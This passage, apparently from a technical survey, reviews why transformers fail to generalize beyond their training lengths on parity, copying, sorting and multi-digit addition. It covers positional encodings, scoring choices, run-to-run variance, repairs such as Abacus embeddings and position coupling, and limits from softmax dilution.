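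Scratchpads worked better in the prompt than in fine-tuning. Anil and colleagues gave a 128-billion-parameter LaMDA a few short worked examples, phrased as a story about people flipping a coin, without fine-tuning it. The model then wrote out solutions for up to 20 flips, with accuracy well above chance.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, compared transformers with recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update a state of fixed size. They trained small networks from scratch on inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested them at lengths 41 to 500. On parity, the best of 150 transformer runs (ten seeds, three learning rates and five choices of positional encoding) scored 52.0%, where chance is 50%. In a further test with up to 25 layers and ten million training steps, no score exceeded 52.0%. A simple recurrent network reached 100%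 in its best run and averaged 95.5%.

On parity, the recurrent network's internal states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the parity so far and the last symbol read. This is close to the two-state machine for addition. A longer string only requires more updates of the same kind.

Transformers did somewhat better on the related task of finding the final position after a series of moves around a ring of five places. The best run scored 61.9%, where chance is 20%. Its attention spread evenly over the string, so it gave the proportion of each kind of move instead of the number. One extra move changes a proportion less in a longer string, and the network's internal states for the five answers drew closer together as the strings grew.

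Parity remains difficult for transformers, even in a restricted form. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* tests a version in which a string passes only if it contains an even number of a's and no more than a set maximum, which ranged from 4 to 128. Transformers failed on longer strings, although they scored at least 93.8% on comparable counting tasks. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) reviews theoretical results by Kim and Suzuki (2025) and others, which show that parity is much easier to learn when the training data includes scratchpads. Those results concern whether a network can learn parity at all, not whether it then handles longer strings.

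### Copying

On copying, the comparison with recurrent networks is reversed, and transformers generalize better. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) trained models of about 160 million parameters on random strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on strings of up to 1,000, scoring by exact match. A transformer with an encoding called Hard-ALiBi, which restricts some of the attention to the most recent tokens, was almost perfect at 1,000 letters. The accuracy of transformers with other encodings declined gradually as the strings got longer. The accuracy of two networks with a fixed-size state, an LSTM and a newer design called Mamba, fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 letters.

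Parity needs only one bit of memory, but copying requires the network to keep the whole string. A network with a fixed-size state provably gets more than half of all random strings wrong once the strings carry clearly more information than the state can hold. But a state of 1,000 ordinary 32-bit numbers has room for at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A state of that size could easily hold 51 letters, so this limit does not explain a failure just past 50 letters.

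Repeated symbols make copying harder for a network that finds its place by lookup. The Hard-ALiBi transformer looks up the last few letters it has written instead of only the last one, so the lookup is ambiguous only if that whole run occurs twice with different letters after it. To test for this method, Jelassi and colleagues copied one run of letters in each string over another. Accuracy held steady for repeated runs of up to four letters and began to fall at five. The transformer's performance also matched that of a program that looks up runs of exactly five letters.

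The network that passes the length test at 1,000 letters therefore does not copy every string correctly. Random test strings rarely reveal this. There are about 11.9 million possible five-letter runs, so only about one in 11,000 random 50-letter strings contains a repeated run, as do about 4% of 1,000-letter strings. A random 10,000-letter string would contain four repeats on average, so the exact-match score of a perfect five-letter lookup would decline with length even if no resource ran out.

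A lookup of this kind does not work for long binary strings, because there are only 32 different runs of five bits, so any string of more than 36 bits must repeat one. Yet in one experiment by Delétang and colleagues, a transformer that wrote out a binary string twice scored 100% at lengths 41 to 500. They suggest that it used the constant distance between each input symbol and its copy. If both explanations are right, the two networks copy by different methods and fail on different inputs.

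### Sorting

In Delétang and colleagues' sorting task, the input uses only five different symbols, which can repeat, so 421302214 becomes 011222344. Their main experiments used a transformer that fills in the whole answer at once, and they repeated the experiments with the usual kind, which writes one symbol at a time. This difference doesn't matter for parity, where the answer is a single symbol. The table gives the percentage of correct output symbols, averaged over lengths 41 to 500.

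| Task | Chance | At once: best run | At once: mean | One at a time: best run | One at a time: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50 | 52.0 | 50.4 | same | same |
| Binary addition | 50 | 54.3 | 51.7 | 69.0 | 60.2 |
| Writing a string twice | 50 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100 | 92.7 |
| Sorting | 20 | 91.9 | 35.7 | 40.4 | 32.1 |

Sorting a sequence made up of five different symbols requires only counting how often each one occurs, regardless of the input order. This suits a transformer in which every position can use information from every other. Delétang and colleagues think the version that writes one symbol at a time did worse because a mask stops each position from using later ones.

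With relative encodings, training for ten million steps instead of one million lowered the best sorting score at all five depths tested. The score fell from 93.1% to 84.3% with 5 layers and from 93.0% to 65.1% with 25.

A score of 91.9% still means about 22 wrong symbols in an output of 270, the average test length. A sorted output consists of five blocks of identical symbols, and a network whose estimate of how often each symbol occurs is slightly off will misplace the boundaries between blocks and get everything else right. Such a network could score above 90% on per-symbol accuracy and close to zero on exact match.

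### How scoring affects the results

Most work on addition uses exact match, as *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) does. Suppose a network gets each digit right 99% of the time, regardless of the other digits and of the length. Its exact match is then

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82 \quad \text{at 20 digits}, \qquad 0.99^{100} \approx 0.37 \quad \text{at 100 digits.}$$

This decline is smooth, and there is no reason to expect it to begin at N. By contrast, the accuracy of a network that works only up to N stays near 100% up to that length and then drops to chance within a digit or two. For addition, chance is practically zero, since random digits match a 20-digit answer once in $10^{20}$ attempts.

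The results for addition with relative encodings fit neither curve. The standard six-layer network scored 97.2% at 15 digits, or about 99.8% per digit if errors are independent. At that per-digit accuracy it would have scored about 96% at 20 digits, but it scored 21.3%, or about 93% per digit. The error rate per digit therefore rose about fortyfold over five extra digits. Exact-match scoring exaggerates the drop, but per-digit accuracy also fell, and it did so well beyond the training limit of five digits.

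Errors are not really independent. Jelassi and colleagues found that when a network got 57% of 20-digit sums right, its wrong answers usually had only a few wrong digits, mostly the first or second. Exact match scores these near misses the same as random digits. Nearly all the errors were on sums with at least two carries in a row. However, by my calculation about 98% of random 20-digit sums have two carries in a row, including most of those the network got right, so carrying is at best part of the explanation.

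Scratchpads let researchers measure errors at each step. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned a LaMDA model with worked examples in the prompt and found that its error rate per step was roughly constant, so it lost accuracy on longer strings in the way the 99% example describes. Models fine-tuned without such examples also lost accuracy on longer strings, but their error rate rose abruptly once the strings were longer than in training.

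Averaging over lengths can hide where a network fails. In Delétang and colleagues' test, a network that was perfect up to length 80 and at chance from there to 500 would average 54.3%, the same as the best score for binary addition in the main experiments. A network that scored slightly above chance at every length could have the same average, so the accuracy at each length matters too.

Beating chance is also a weak standard. Anil and colleagues trained models to predict the result of short programs that set variables to true or false. As a baseline, they trained another model on the same programs with the lines shuffled, so that it could not follow the steps. On programs longer than those in training, the two did about equally well.

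There is a similar dispute about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 1% with 6 billion parameters to 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, since smoother measures improve steadily. But the 2025 survey also lists tasks, including modular arithmetic, where the jump remained when answers got partial credit. A sudden change in exact-match accuracy may therefore be real, but a second measure is needed to check whether it is.

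### Differences between training runs

Researchers also differ in which runs they report. Delétang and colleagues report the best run, because they want to know whether a type of network can learn the right algorithm. Jelassi and colleagues average three runs for addition, and *Position Coupling* counts a length as solved if the median exact match is above 95%. For parity the choice hardly matters, since the best and the average transformer are both near 50%. For sorting, transformers seem able to handle long inputs if judged by the best run, but usually unable to if judged by the average.

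In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), networks learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written in reverse, while also training on related tasks with up to 32 digits. Addition accuracy was stable up to 16 digits and low beyond 32. Between 17 and 32 digits, it varied widely among five random seeds with identical training data, and it also fluctuated during training. Anil and colleagues found similar variation for parity when they changed the learning rate and the number of examples per training step. The models had nearly the same error inside the training range but very different accuracy outside it.

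The claim that a model fails beyond N therefore applies only to one trained network. Another network with the same design, data and accuracy on short inputs may fail at a much greater length or not at all. Results sometimes vary little between runs, as with the fixed-depth networks that Kuo and colleagues trained on binary addition. Where they vary a lot, one possible reason is that different runs learn different algorithms, as Gatmiry and colleagues found for sorting.

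## How positional encodings fail on longer inputs, and changes that extend the range

Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers on sums with at most five digits. Replacing absolute positional encodings with relative ones raised the length at which addition collapsed from 6 digits to about 20. The positional encoding therefore explains a good part of the failure on sums, and most known repairs change it.

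### What each encoding feeds into attention

*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) describes how positional encodings differ in their effect on the attention score, the product of the query $q_t$ at position $t$ and the key $k_i$ at an earlier position $i$. Lowering one token's score by 1 divides its softmax weight, relative to the others, by about 2.7.

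With learned absolute positions, each token enters the first layer as the sum of its own vector $x_j$ and a trained position vector $p_j$, so the score there is

$$(x_t + p_t)^\top W_Q^\top W_K (x_i + p_i),$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the trained matrices that produce queries and keys. Multiplied out, this has four terms, and three of them contain a position vector. Beyond N, the position vectors are missing or untrained, so the network has no usable values for those terms.

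Sinusoidal position vectors come from a formula instead. The vector for position $j$ consists of the values $\sin(\omega_m j)$ and $\cos(\omega_m j)$ for a series of frequencies $\omega_m = 10000^{-2m/d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the vector. The formula also gives vectors for positions beyond N, but the model was not trained on them. The fastest waves repeat every few tokens, while the slowest take about 60,000 tokens. If training stops at position 40, about four fifths of the waves have not completed a cycle, so longer inputs bring values that never occurred in training.

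Rotary positions, which the LLaMA language models use, turn each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. For vectors with two entries, the score is

$$q_t^\top R\big((i-t)\theta\big)\, k_i,$$

where $R(\varphi)$ is a rotation by the angle $\varphi$. Only the distance between the two tokens affects the score. In longer vectors, each pair of entries turns at its own speed, and the slow pairs have the same problem as the slow waves. Distances greater than any in training turn them to angles that the network has never had to handle.

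The language model T5 uses a simpler relative encoding, which adds a trained number to the score:

$$q_t^\top k_i + b_{\text{bucket}(t-i)}.$$

The original version has 32 such numbers, called biases. Each distance up to 15 has its own bias, greater distances share biases in increasingly wide groups, and all distances above 112 share the last one. Every distance therefore has a bias, although training may not have adjusted those for the longest distances. But because distances 99 to 112 share one bias, the encoding alone cannot distinguish the token 100 places back from the one 101 places back.

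ALiBi subtracts a penalty that grows with distance:

$$q_t^\top k_i - m\,(t-i).$$

Each layer runs several copies of attention, called heads, and each head has its own slope $m$, fixed before training. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. In the steepest head, the penalty divides the weight of a token 20 places back by about 22,000, and of one 40 places back by about 485 million. In the shallowest head, it reduces the weight at 40 places by only 14%. When two related tokens are further apart in a longer input, the penalty between them grows, but the match between query and key does not grow to compensate.

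NoPE, a transformer with no explicit positional encoding, computes attention scores from $q_t^\top k_i$ alone. With a causal mask, as in GPT models, it can still compute each token's position. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove this by constructing a head that attends equally to all $t$ tokens so far, with value 1 for the start token and 0 for the rest. The head outputs $1/t$, from which later layers can recover $t$ and compute distances. On longer inputs, $1/t$ falls below any value seen in training, and neighbouring positions become harder to distinguish. The values for positions 20 and 21 differ by 0.0024, and those for 200 and 201 by 0.000025. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training finds them. In the NoPE networks that Kazemnejad and colleagues trained, attention looked most like T5's.

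### Which encodings extrapolate best

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained a network of about 107 million parameters from scratch with each of these encodings except learned absolute positions. The ten tasks included copying, addition, sorting and parity. For most tasks, training lengths ran up to 20 and test lengths up to 40, with three seeds for each combination of task and encoding. Nearly all the networks were close to perfect at the training lengths. On longer inputs, NoPE had the best average rank, and T5's encoding was close behind. ALiBi ranked in the middle, and rotary and sinusoidal positions ranked last.

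An average rank does not show how well the top method did, and in the tests that *Position Coupling* reports, NoPE did not generalize well to longer sums. The ranking also depends on the type of network. In *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) used transformers without a mask, which need a positional encoding to detect order. Without one, the best run on binary addition scored 50.1%, which is chance.

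Rotary positions also failed in a larger experiment. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained three 1.3-billion-parameter models to predict program code in windows of 1,024 tokens. On files of 1,500 to 1,750 tokens, the rotary model's perplexity was 2.1 with 1,024 tokens of context, 2.7 with 1,200 and 252 with 1,400. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. With 1,400 tokens of context, the NoPE model's perplexity was still 2.1 and the ALiBi model's was 2.3.

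Good perplexity on long texts is weak evidence that a model can do arithmetic on long inputs. Chi and colleagues (2023), as cited by Kazemnejad and colleagues, reproduced ALiBi's results on longer texts by hiding everything outside a window of recent tokens. Recent tokens are often enough to predict the next one, but computing a sum may require digits that are far back in the input.

### Why addition depends on position

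Adding two numbers involves finding the two digits in each column and adding them with any carry. The second step has the same 200 possible inputs however long the numbers are. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats finding the digits as the main difficulty.

Suppose a network with learned absolute positional encodings trains only on sums of two five-digit numbers and writes the answer with the units digit first. The first number occupies positions 1 to 5, the plus sign 6, the second number 7 to 11 and the equals sign 12. At position 12, the network outputs the units digit, which depends on the digits at positions 5 and 11. At position 14, it outputs the hundreds digit, which depends on the digits at positions 3 and 9.

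When the network is given 123456 + 234567, which is 358023, the equals sign moves to position 14, and the units digits, 6 and 7, are at positions 6 and 13. In training, position 6 always held the plus sign and position 13 always held the first digit of the answer. The correct units digit is 3. If the network chooses which digits to add by the position of the answer digit it is writing, it reads positions 3 and 9, as it did for the hundreds. These hold a 3 from the thousands column and a 3 from the ten-thousands column, so it writes 6 (or 7 if it also adds a carry). If it chooses by the answer digit's distance from the equals sign, it reads positions 5 and 11, which hold a 5 from the tens and a 5 from the hundreds, so it writes 0.

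Relative positions do not remove the problem in this layout. The second number's units digit is always one place before the equals sign, but the first number's units digit is seven places before it in training and eight in the test, where the plus sign is seven places before it instead.

In *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2024) pad both numbers on the left to a fixed width, so that digits in the same column are always the same distance apart, however long the numbers are. If the width is 20, that distance is 21 places. They trained networks on numbers of up to five digits. Accuracy dropped drastically at six digits with absolute positions, but with relative positions it stayed high well beyond the training range, declining gradually until it fell abruptly at 50 digits. At that length the numbers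 filled the whole width, so for the first time no padding separated them. The researchers think the network had learned to rely on the padding.

Padding changes how an absolute encoding fails. The units digits now stay in the same place, and only the new columns on the left are unfamiliar. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, argue that a network trained on n-digit numbers in such a layout learns the function

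$$\hat f(a,b) = (a \bmod 10^n) + (b \bmod 10^n).$$

The formula adds the last n digits of each number and ignores the rest. In training, the (n+1)-th digit of the answer was only ever a carry, so the network learned to write only 0 or 1 there. For n = 5 and the sum above, the formula gives 23456 + 34567 = 58023, which has the right last five digits but lacks the leading 3. The formula keeps a carry into the sixth column, which a five-digit mileage counter would drop. For 160000 + 150000, the formula gives 110000, while the counter would show 10000.

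The derivation assumes unlimited training, but experiments by Xu and colleagues support it for absolute positions. In networks trained on four or five digits, accuracy approached 100% in the columns covered in training, dropped sharply in the next column to the left, and stayed near zero beyond that.

Xu and colleagues' theory of relative positions fits the evidence less well. It predicts errors only when a chain of carries is too long for the network to have learned, which happens with a probability below 1 in $10^{n-1}$, or 1 in 10,000 for n = 5. They cite Jelassi and colleagues' results as support, but the standard six-layer network in that study, trained on five digits with relative positions, got almost four in five 20-digit sums wrong. Something other than carry chains must have caused most of those errors.

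Absolute encodings can still fail on longer inputs after the vectors for later positions have been trained. To train those vectors, Sabbaghi and colleagues added zeros to the end of the numbers in short sums, so that 12 + 34 also appeared as 12000 + 34000. The network was more than 99.9% accurate on these shifted sums but still failed on longer ones. On ten-digit sums, most of its errors were in the units digit, although it could add single-digit numbers. In training, the units digits had been zeros whenever there were digits far to the left, and the network had apparently learned this pattern, which does not hold for ordinary long numbers.

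### Addition modulo 100 and modulo 101

Whether new positions cause errors also depends on the function. Addition modulo 100 gives the remainder when the sum is divided by 100, which is the sum's last two digits. Xu and colleagues trained six-layer networks with learned absolute positions on sums with four-digit numbers, one network for each modulus, and tested them on numbers of up to nine digits. The table gives the networks' percentage accuracy and the accuracy their theory predicts for sufficiently long numbers.

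| Modulus | 4 digits | 5 digits | 6 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 101 | 100 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 150 | 100 | 33.2 | 33.6 | 32.3 | 33.7 | 33.3 |
| 200 | 100 | 99.8 | 98.9 | 93.7 | 93.5 | 100 |
| 201 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The prediction follows if every network ignores all digits beyond the last four. Ignoring them doesn't change a sum modulo 100, because they only add multiples of 10,000, which are also multiples of 100. For example, 11234 + 15678 and 34 + 78 both end in 12.

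Ignoring the leading digits does matter for modulo 101, because 10,000 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101. With two five-digit numbers, it changes the remainder by the sum of their leading digits. That sum is between 2 and 18, so the answer is always wrong and the measured accuracy is exactly zero. With six-digit numbers, the ignored parts have two digits each, and in about 1% of cases they add up to 101, which makes the answer right by accident. For modulo 150, ignoring the leading parts doesn't change the remainder when their sum is divisible by 3, which happens a third of the time.

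By this account, the networks for modulo 100 and modulo 101 treat the extra digits in the same way, but only the modulo 100 network passes the length test. Its pass does not show that it can use positions beyond its training range, because the function never requires them. Extra digits can still disturb a network a little. They should make no difference for modulo 200 either, but accuracy fell to 93.5% at nine digits.

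### Changes that extend the range

For each training input of $n$ tokens, Ruoss and colleagues drew $n$ different numbers between 1 and 2,048, sorted them and used them as the positions. Five tokens might receive the positions 12, 380, 381, 977 and 1,650. Training on inputs of at most 40 symbols therefore covered position numbers up to 2,048, so a test input of 500 symbols had no unfamiliar positions. Over 15 tasks, the average accuracy of the best runs at lengths 41 to 500 rose by 12 percentage points. The best score for reversing a string rose from 62.3% to 95.1%, and for sorting from 91.9% to 100%.

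Binary addition improved only from 54.3% to 64.5%, probably because random position numbers preserve the order of the tokens but not their distances, so digits of the same column are no longer a fixed number of steps apart. The best parity score rose only from 51.9% to 52.6%, which is close to chance. Parity doesn't depend on the order of the symbols, so a better signal of position is unlikely to help, and the failure needs another explanation.

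For addition, the successful repairs mark the columns. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues had introduced index hints, letters that label each column in the text itself, so that 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. The network can find matching digits by looking up the same letter, without measuring any distance. Zhou, Alon and colleagues combined the hints with three other changes. They reversed all numbers, so that each digit of the answer depends only on two input digits and the carry from the step before. They used randomized positions, and a relative encoding called FIRE, which adds to each score the bias

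$$f\!\left(\frac{\log(c\,(t-i)+1)}{\log(c\,\max(L,t)+1)}\right).$$

Here $f$ is a small trained network, and $c$ and $L$ are trained numbers. Dividing the distance by a term that grows with the current position always keeps the fraction between 0 and 1, so $f$ receives values in its usual range even when the input is very long.

The models were trained on 30 million sums of numbers with up to 40 digits, and the best of ten runs was more than 98% accurate on 100-digit numbers. Without index hints, no encoding generalized to longer numbers, and NoPE and FIRE did poorly even on 40-digit numbers, which were within the training range.

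The other runs were much less successful. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* reports that results ranged from near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits to 0% at 90. All ten FIRE runs used the same data in the same order and reached nearly zero training error, so only their random starting weights could have caused the differences. Zhou and colleagues also combined three sets of starting weights with five orders of the training data, and found that the order mattered too. Excluding two runs with almost no correct answers, over 90% of the wrong answers at 100 digits had just one wrong digit. Errors were about as common in sums without carries as in sums with them.

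Abacus embeddings, from *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, mark each digit's column in the positional encoding instead of in the text. Numbers are written units digit first, and digits in the same column share a position number. During training, this numbering starts at a random point between 1 and 100. If it starts at 37, units digits have position 37, tens digits 38 and hundreds digits 39. At test time it starts at 1. Networks trained on up to 20 digits averaged 92.9% accuracy on longer sums of up to 100 digits. Feeding the input into every layer and reusing the same layers in a loop raised this to 99.1%.

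The random start also limits how long the sums can be. A 20-digit number whose numbering starts at 100 ends at position 119, and a carry can take the answer to 120, so higher position numbers never occur in training. The longest sums the researchers report solving have 120 digits, which is about this limit. They note that a wider range of starting points would allow longer sums but require the network to train on more position vectors.

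*Position Coupling* developed nearly the same idea independently. Its example is 653 + 49 = 702, which the network receives as 653 + 049 = 2070, with the answer reversed and padded. If the numbering starts at 6, the positions are:

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

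At the equals sign, which has position 9, the network needs to read the two digits with position 8. After it writes the 2, which has position 8, it needs to read the digits with position 7. For sums of any length, the rule is to read the digits whose position number is one lower. The paper proves that a single layer with two heads can add numbers whose length grows exponentially with the size of the network's vectors. Attention in the trained one-layer networks looked very similar to attention in the network constructed for the proof.

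One-layer networks trained on numbers of up to 10 digits worked up to 70 digits, those trained on up to 20 worked up to 135, and those trained on up to 30 or 40 worked up to 200. The researchers chose a position table that ends at 200 digits, so the last figure may reflect only the table's size. The 70-digit limit must have another cause, because the columns are still correctly marked there and random starting points in training had covered the later positions too.

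*Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to sums of many numbers. The network writes running totals in a scratchpad, so at each step it only has to add the next number to the latest total. For 57 + 48 + 96, the totals are 0, 57, 105 and 201, each written with its digits reversed. Each token has two position numbers, one for its column and one for the number or running total it belongs to. Networks trained on at most 10 numbers of at most 10 digits had a median accuracy of at least 90% for up to 30 numbers of 30 digits. Networks with NoPE or FIRE failed completely at 13 numbers of 13 digits, even with the same scratchpad.

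The combination also worked for parity, where each entry in the running-parity scratchpad has the same position number as the bit it belongs to. These networks were nearly perfect up to 100 bits. Networks that used the scratchpad with NoPE or FIRE instead of shared positions did well only up to 35 bits, and those without a scratchpad fell to chance just beyond the training range. The combination improved multiplication as well. Networks trained to multiply numbers of at most 10 digits each had a median accuracy of at least 78.55% when one number had up to 20 digits and the other up to 15.

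In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) changed the training data rather than the encoding. They trained a small NoPE network on reversed sums of up to 16 digits. The network then answered 50,000 sums with 17 digits, and they trained it further on its own unchecked answers together with the old data. Each round added one more digit, and the network was eventually nearly perfect on sums of up to 100 digits.

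This can work only if the network is usually right one digit beyond its current range, since otherwise its errors would enter the training data and compound. That did happen in multiplication, until the researchers filtered out answers that were too short or that disagreed with the majority of several trained models. For addition, the method shows that failure need not begin immediately after N. But by the end, the network has trained on every length up to about 100, so its accuracy at those lengths is not length generalization in the usual sense.

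### Retraining and fixed-weights tests

All the repairs above produce new weights. Randomized positions, index hints, Abacus embeddings and position coupling (with or without a scratchpad) require training a new network. Training on self-generated examples changes the weights in every round, and training on the long examples that Jelassi and colleagues added to their multiplication data also changed them.

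A successful repair of this kind shows what the architecture can learn. The results for addition refute the view that transformers can add only at lengths they have trained on. They do not show what the unrepaired networks had learned, because marking the columns could help for two reasons. The unrepaired network may have had one general method for adding a column but read the wrong digits on longer inputs. Or it may have learned a separate method for each position because its encoding made that easy, while the repaired network had to learn one method for all columns. A network retrained with marked columns would succeed in either case.

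Deciding between them requires evidence from the network that failed. A fixed-weights test changes how the input positions are numbered, or a resource such as the number of layers used, without changing the trained weights. This is like giving a calculator more memory and changing nothing else.

Position interpolation comes close to such a test. It compresses a long input's position numbers into the range used in training, and in its simplest form it needs no further training. (Scaling attention scores with length also leaves the weights unchanged, but addresses a different failure.) Zhou and colleagues remark that interpolation lets rotary models read longer texts but does not necessarily help with algorithmic tasks. In arithmetic, if the position numbers are halved, neighbouring digits are half a step apart, a distance that never occurred in training, so a failure after interpolation might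 be due to the new numbering.

A fairer test would use only position numbers that appeared in training. The network in the worked example was trained on five-digit sums without padding. To test it on 123456 + 234567, one could give the last five digits of each number, the plus and equals signs, and the answer the same positions as in training, and let each leading digit share the position of the digit to its right. If the network then gets the units digit right, its earlier error there came from the position numbering; if not, the numbering was not the only problem. The test is less informative about the sixth column, because no position in training stood for the sixth digit of an input number, so the weights may contain nothing that would add it.

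A failed network's errors are also evidence about its weights. Zhou and colleagues examined 11-digit sums from networks trained on 10 digits and found that the networks often summed digits next to the correct ones. This suggests that these networks could still add a column but selected the wrong digits for it. Jelassi and colleagues found signs that their networks with absolute positions had instead learned each digit of the answer separately. Two networks can thus fail just beyond N for different reasons, and their exact-match scores at longer lengths would be similar.

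## How attention precision and fixed depth limit input length

Better positional encodings help a great deal with addition but hardly at all with parity. A trained transformer also has a fixed limit on how strongly its attention can favour one token over the others, and a fixed number of layers, however long its input is.

### Softmax dilution

Suppose the right token's score is higher by D than the scores of the other n − 1 tokens, which all tie. Its softmax weight is then

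$$\frac{e^D}{e^D + n - 1}.$$

If the relevant token's attention score exceeds every other token's by D = 5, its attention weight is about 0.89 in an input of n = 20 tokens, 0.60 at n = 100 and 0.13 at n = 1,000. This fall is called softmax dilution, and it happens because more tokens share a total weight of 1. At n = 1,000, the relevant token still has 148 times the weight of any other token, but attention returns a weighted average, and the other 999 tokens together have 87% of the weight. To keep the relevant token's weight at one half, D must equal ln(n − 1), so it must grow by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length.

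Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that in a trained transformer with ordinary attention, the weight on any single token must approach zero as the input grows. If the scores for $n$ tokens all lie within a range of width δ, no token's weight can exceed $e^{\delta}/n$. The range stays bounded at every input length because the vectors entering the first layer come from a finite vocabulary, and each layer maps bounded sets of vectors to bounded sets. The proof does not cover attention restricted to a fixed window of tokens, or positional encodings whose values grow without limit.

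The theorem doesn't give the length at which dilution sets in, which could be a hundred tokens or a trillion. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread δ in two of Google's Gemma language models as they processed about 4,000 tokens of program code. In the smaller model, δ averaged 5.69 across attention heads, with a maximum of 14.78. At that length, a head with the average spread can give a single token at most 7% of its attention, while the head with the largest spread can give one token up to 99.8%. The larger model had a head with a spread of 32.74, which could in principle give one token more than half of its attention in inputs of up to about 160 trillion tokens.

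Dilution is also gradual. In the earlier example of networks trained on five-digit sums, a problem takes 12 tokens through the equals sign, and a six-digit problem takes 14. With D = 5, the right token's weight falls only from 0.93 to 0.92. So dilution cannot explain why accuracy collapses one digit beyond the training range, although it could contribute to a slow decline over hundreds of digits.

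To isolate the effect, Veličković and colleagues trained a network with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set of at most 16 and report one of that item's features. They then tested the network on larger sets, with and without a rule that sharpens attention when it is too spread out. The rule lowers the softmax temperature, a number that divides all the scores, without changing the trained weights. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten seeds.

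| Items | 16 | 128 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 98.6 | 89.7 | 53.8 | 22.6 | 12.4 |
| Sharpened attention | 98.6 | 89.9 | 57.7 | 24.9 | 14.0 |

This test keeps the weights fixed, and sharpening attention recovers only a small part of the loss. The sharpening rule may be poor, but the researchers also found that in large sets the wrong item sometimes has the highest score, in which case sharper attention makes the answer worse. The task also gets harder as the set grows. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the largest and the second largest is 1/17 in a set of 16 and 1/16,385 in a set of 16,384. The score advantage D therefore shrinks as n grows. Column addition does not get harder in this way, because a digit either belongs to the column or does not.

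Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, found dilution in a simpler task, deciding whether a string of bits starts with a 1. They trained small transformers on strings of length 10, 30, 100 or 300 and tested them at length 1,000. Those trained at length 10 did hardly better than guessing. The shorter the training strings, the less attention the transformers put on the first bit of a long string, so the other bits could outweigh it.

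Their remedy multiplies all attention scores by log n. If the right token's score exceeds the others by c, the gap becomes c log n and the token's weight becomes $n^c/(n^c + n - 1)$, which for c = 1 stays just above one half at every length. Networks trained with this change had perfect accuracy at length 1,000 regardless of their training length. The change also slightly improved English-to-Vietnamese translation. For networks trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones, it raised the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, from 11.4 to 12.4.

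Attention can also be too sharp. According to *SSA* (2025), when an input contains very large numbers, softmax can put nearly all its weight on a single token, even if that token is irrelevant. Scaling up the scores would make this worse.

### Parity and the influence of a single bit

Every bit matters equally in parity, so the network does not need to single out one token. A head that attends evenly to n bits outputs the proportion of ones, and flipping one bit changes that proportion by 1/n. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2020) proved a similar bound for whole transformers. Changing one input symbol changes the output by at most a constant divided by n, provided that the steps between attention operations magnify differences by only a limited factor.

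The bound limits how confident a transformer can be, but not whether it is right. Chiang and Cholak explain that a network could classify every string correctly while its probability for the correct answer approached one half as strings got longer. They built such a network by hand, with two layers. For the string 01101, which has three ones, its input is a start token at position 0 and the bits at positions 1 to 5, so there are n = 6 tokens.

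1. One head attends evenly to all six tokens and computes k/n, the number of ones divided by n, which is 3/6.
2. Each position i compares its own value i/n with k/n. Position 3 stores a marker of size 1/6, and all the others store 0.
3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. Subtracting the second head's output from the first's gives a positive number if the marker is at an odd position.

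For even n the final number is

$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2},$$

where c sets how strongly the heads favour their positions. With c = 1, the network gives the answer "odd" for 01101 a probability of 51.1%. For a string of 999 bits with an odd number of ones, the probability is 50.00004%. Chiang and Cholak ran the network on random strings of up to 1,000 bits and it was always right. Even if every earlier step were exact, storing the final probability as an ordinary 32-bit number would round it to exactly one half beyond about 3,600 tokens.

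Layer normalization, a standard step that rescales each vector to a fixed size, can raise the network's confidence by magnifying small differences. Implementations add a small constant ε to avoid dividing by zero, which limits the magnification. With ε set to zero, Chiang and Cholak could make the network as confident as they liked at every input length.

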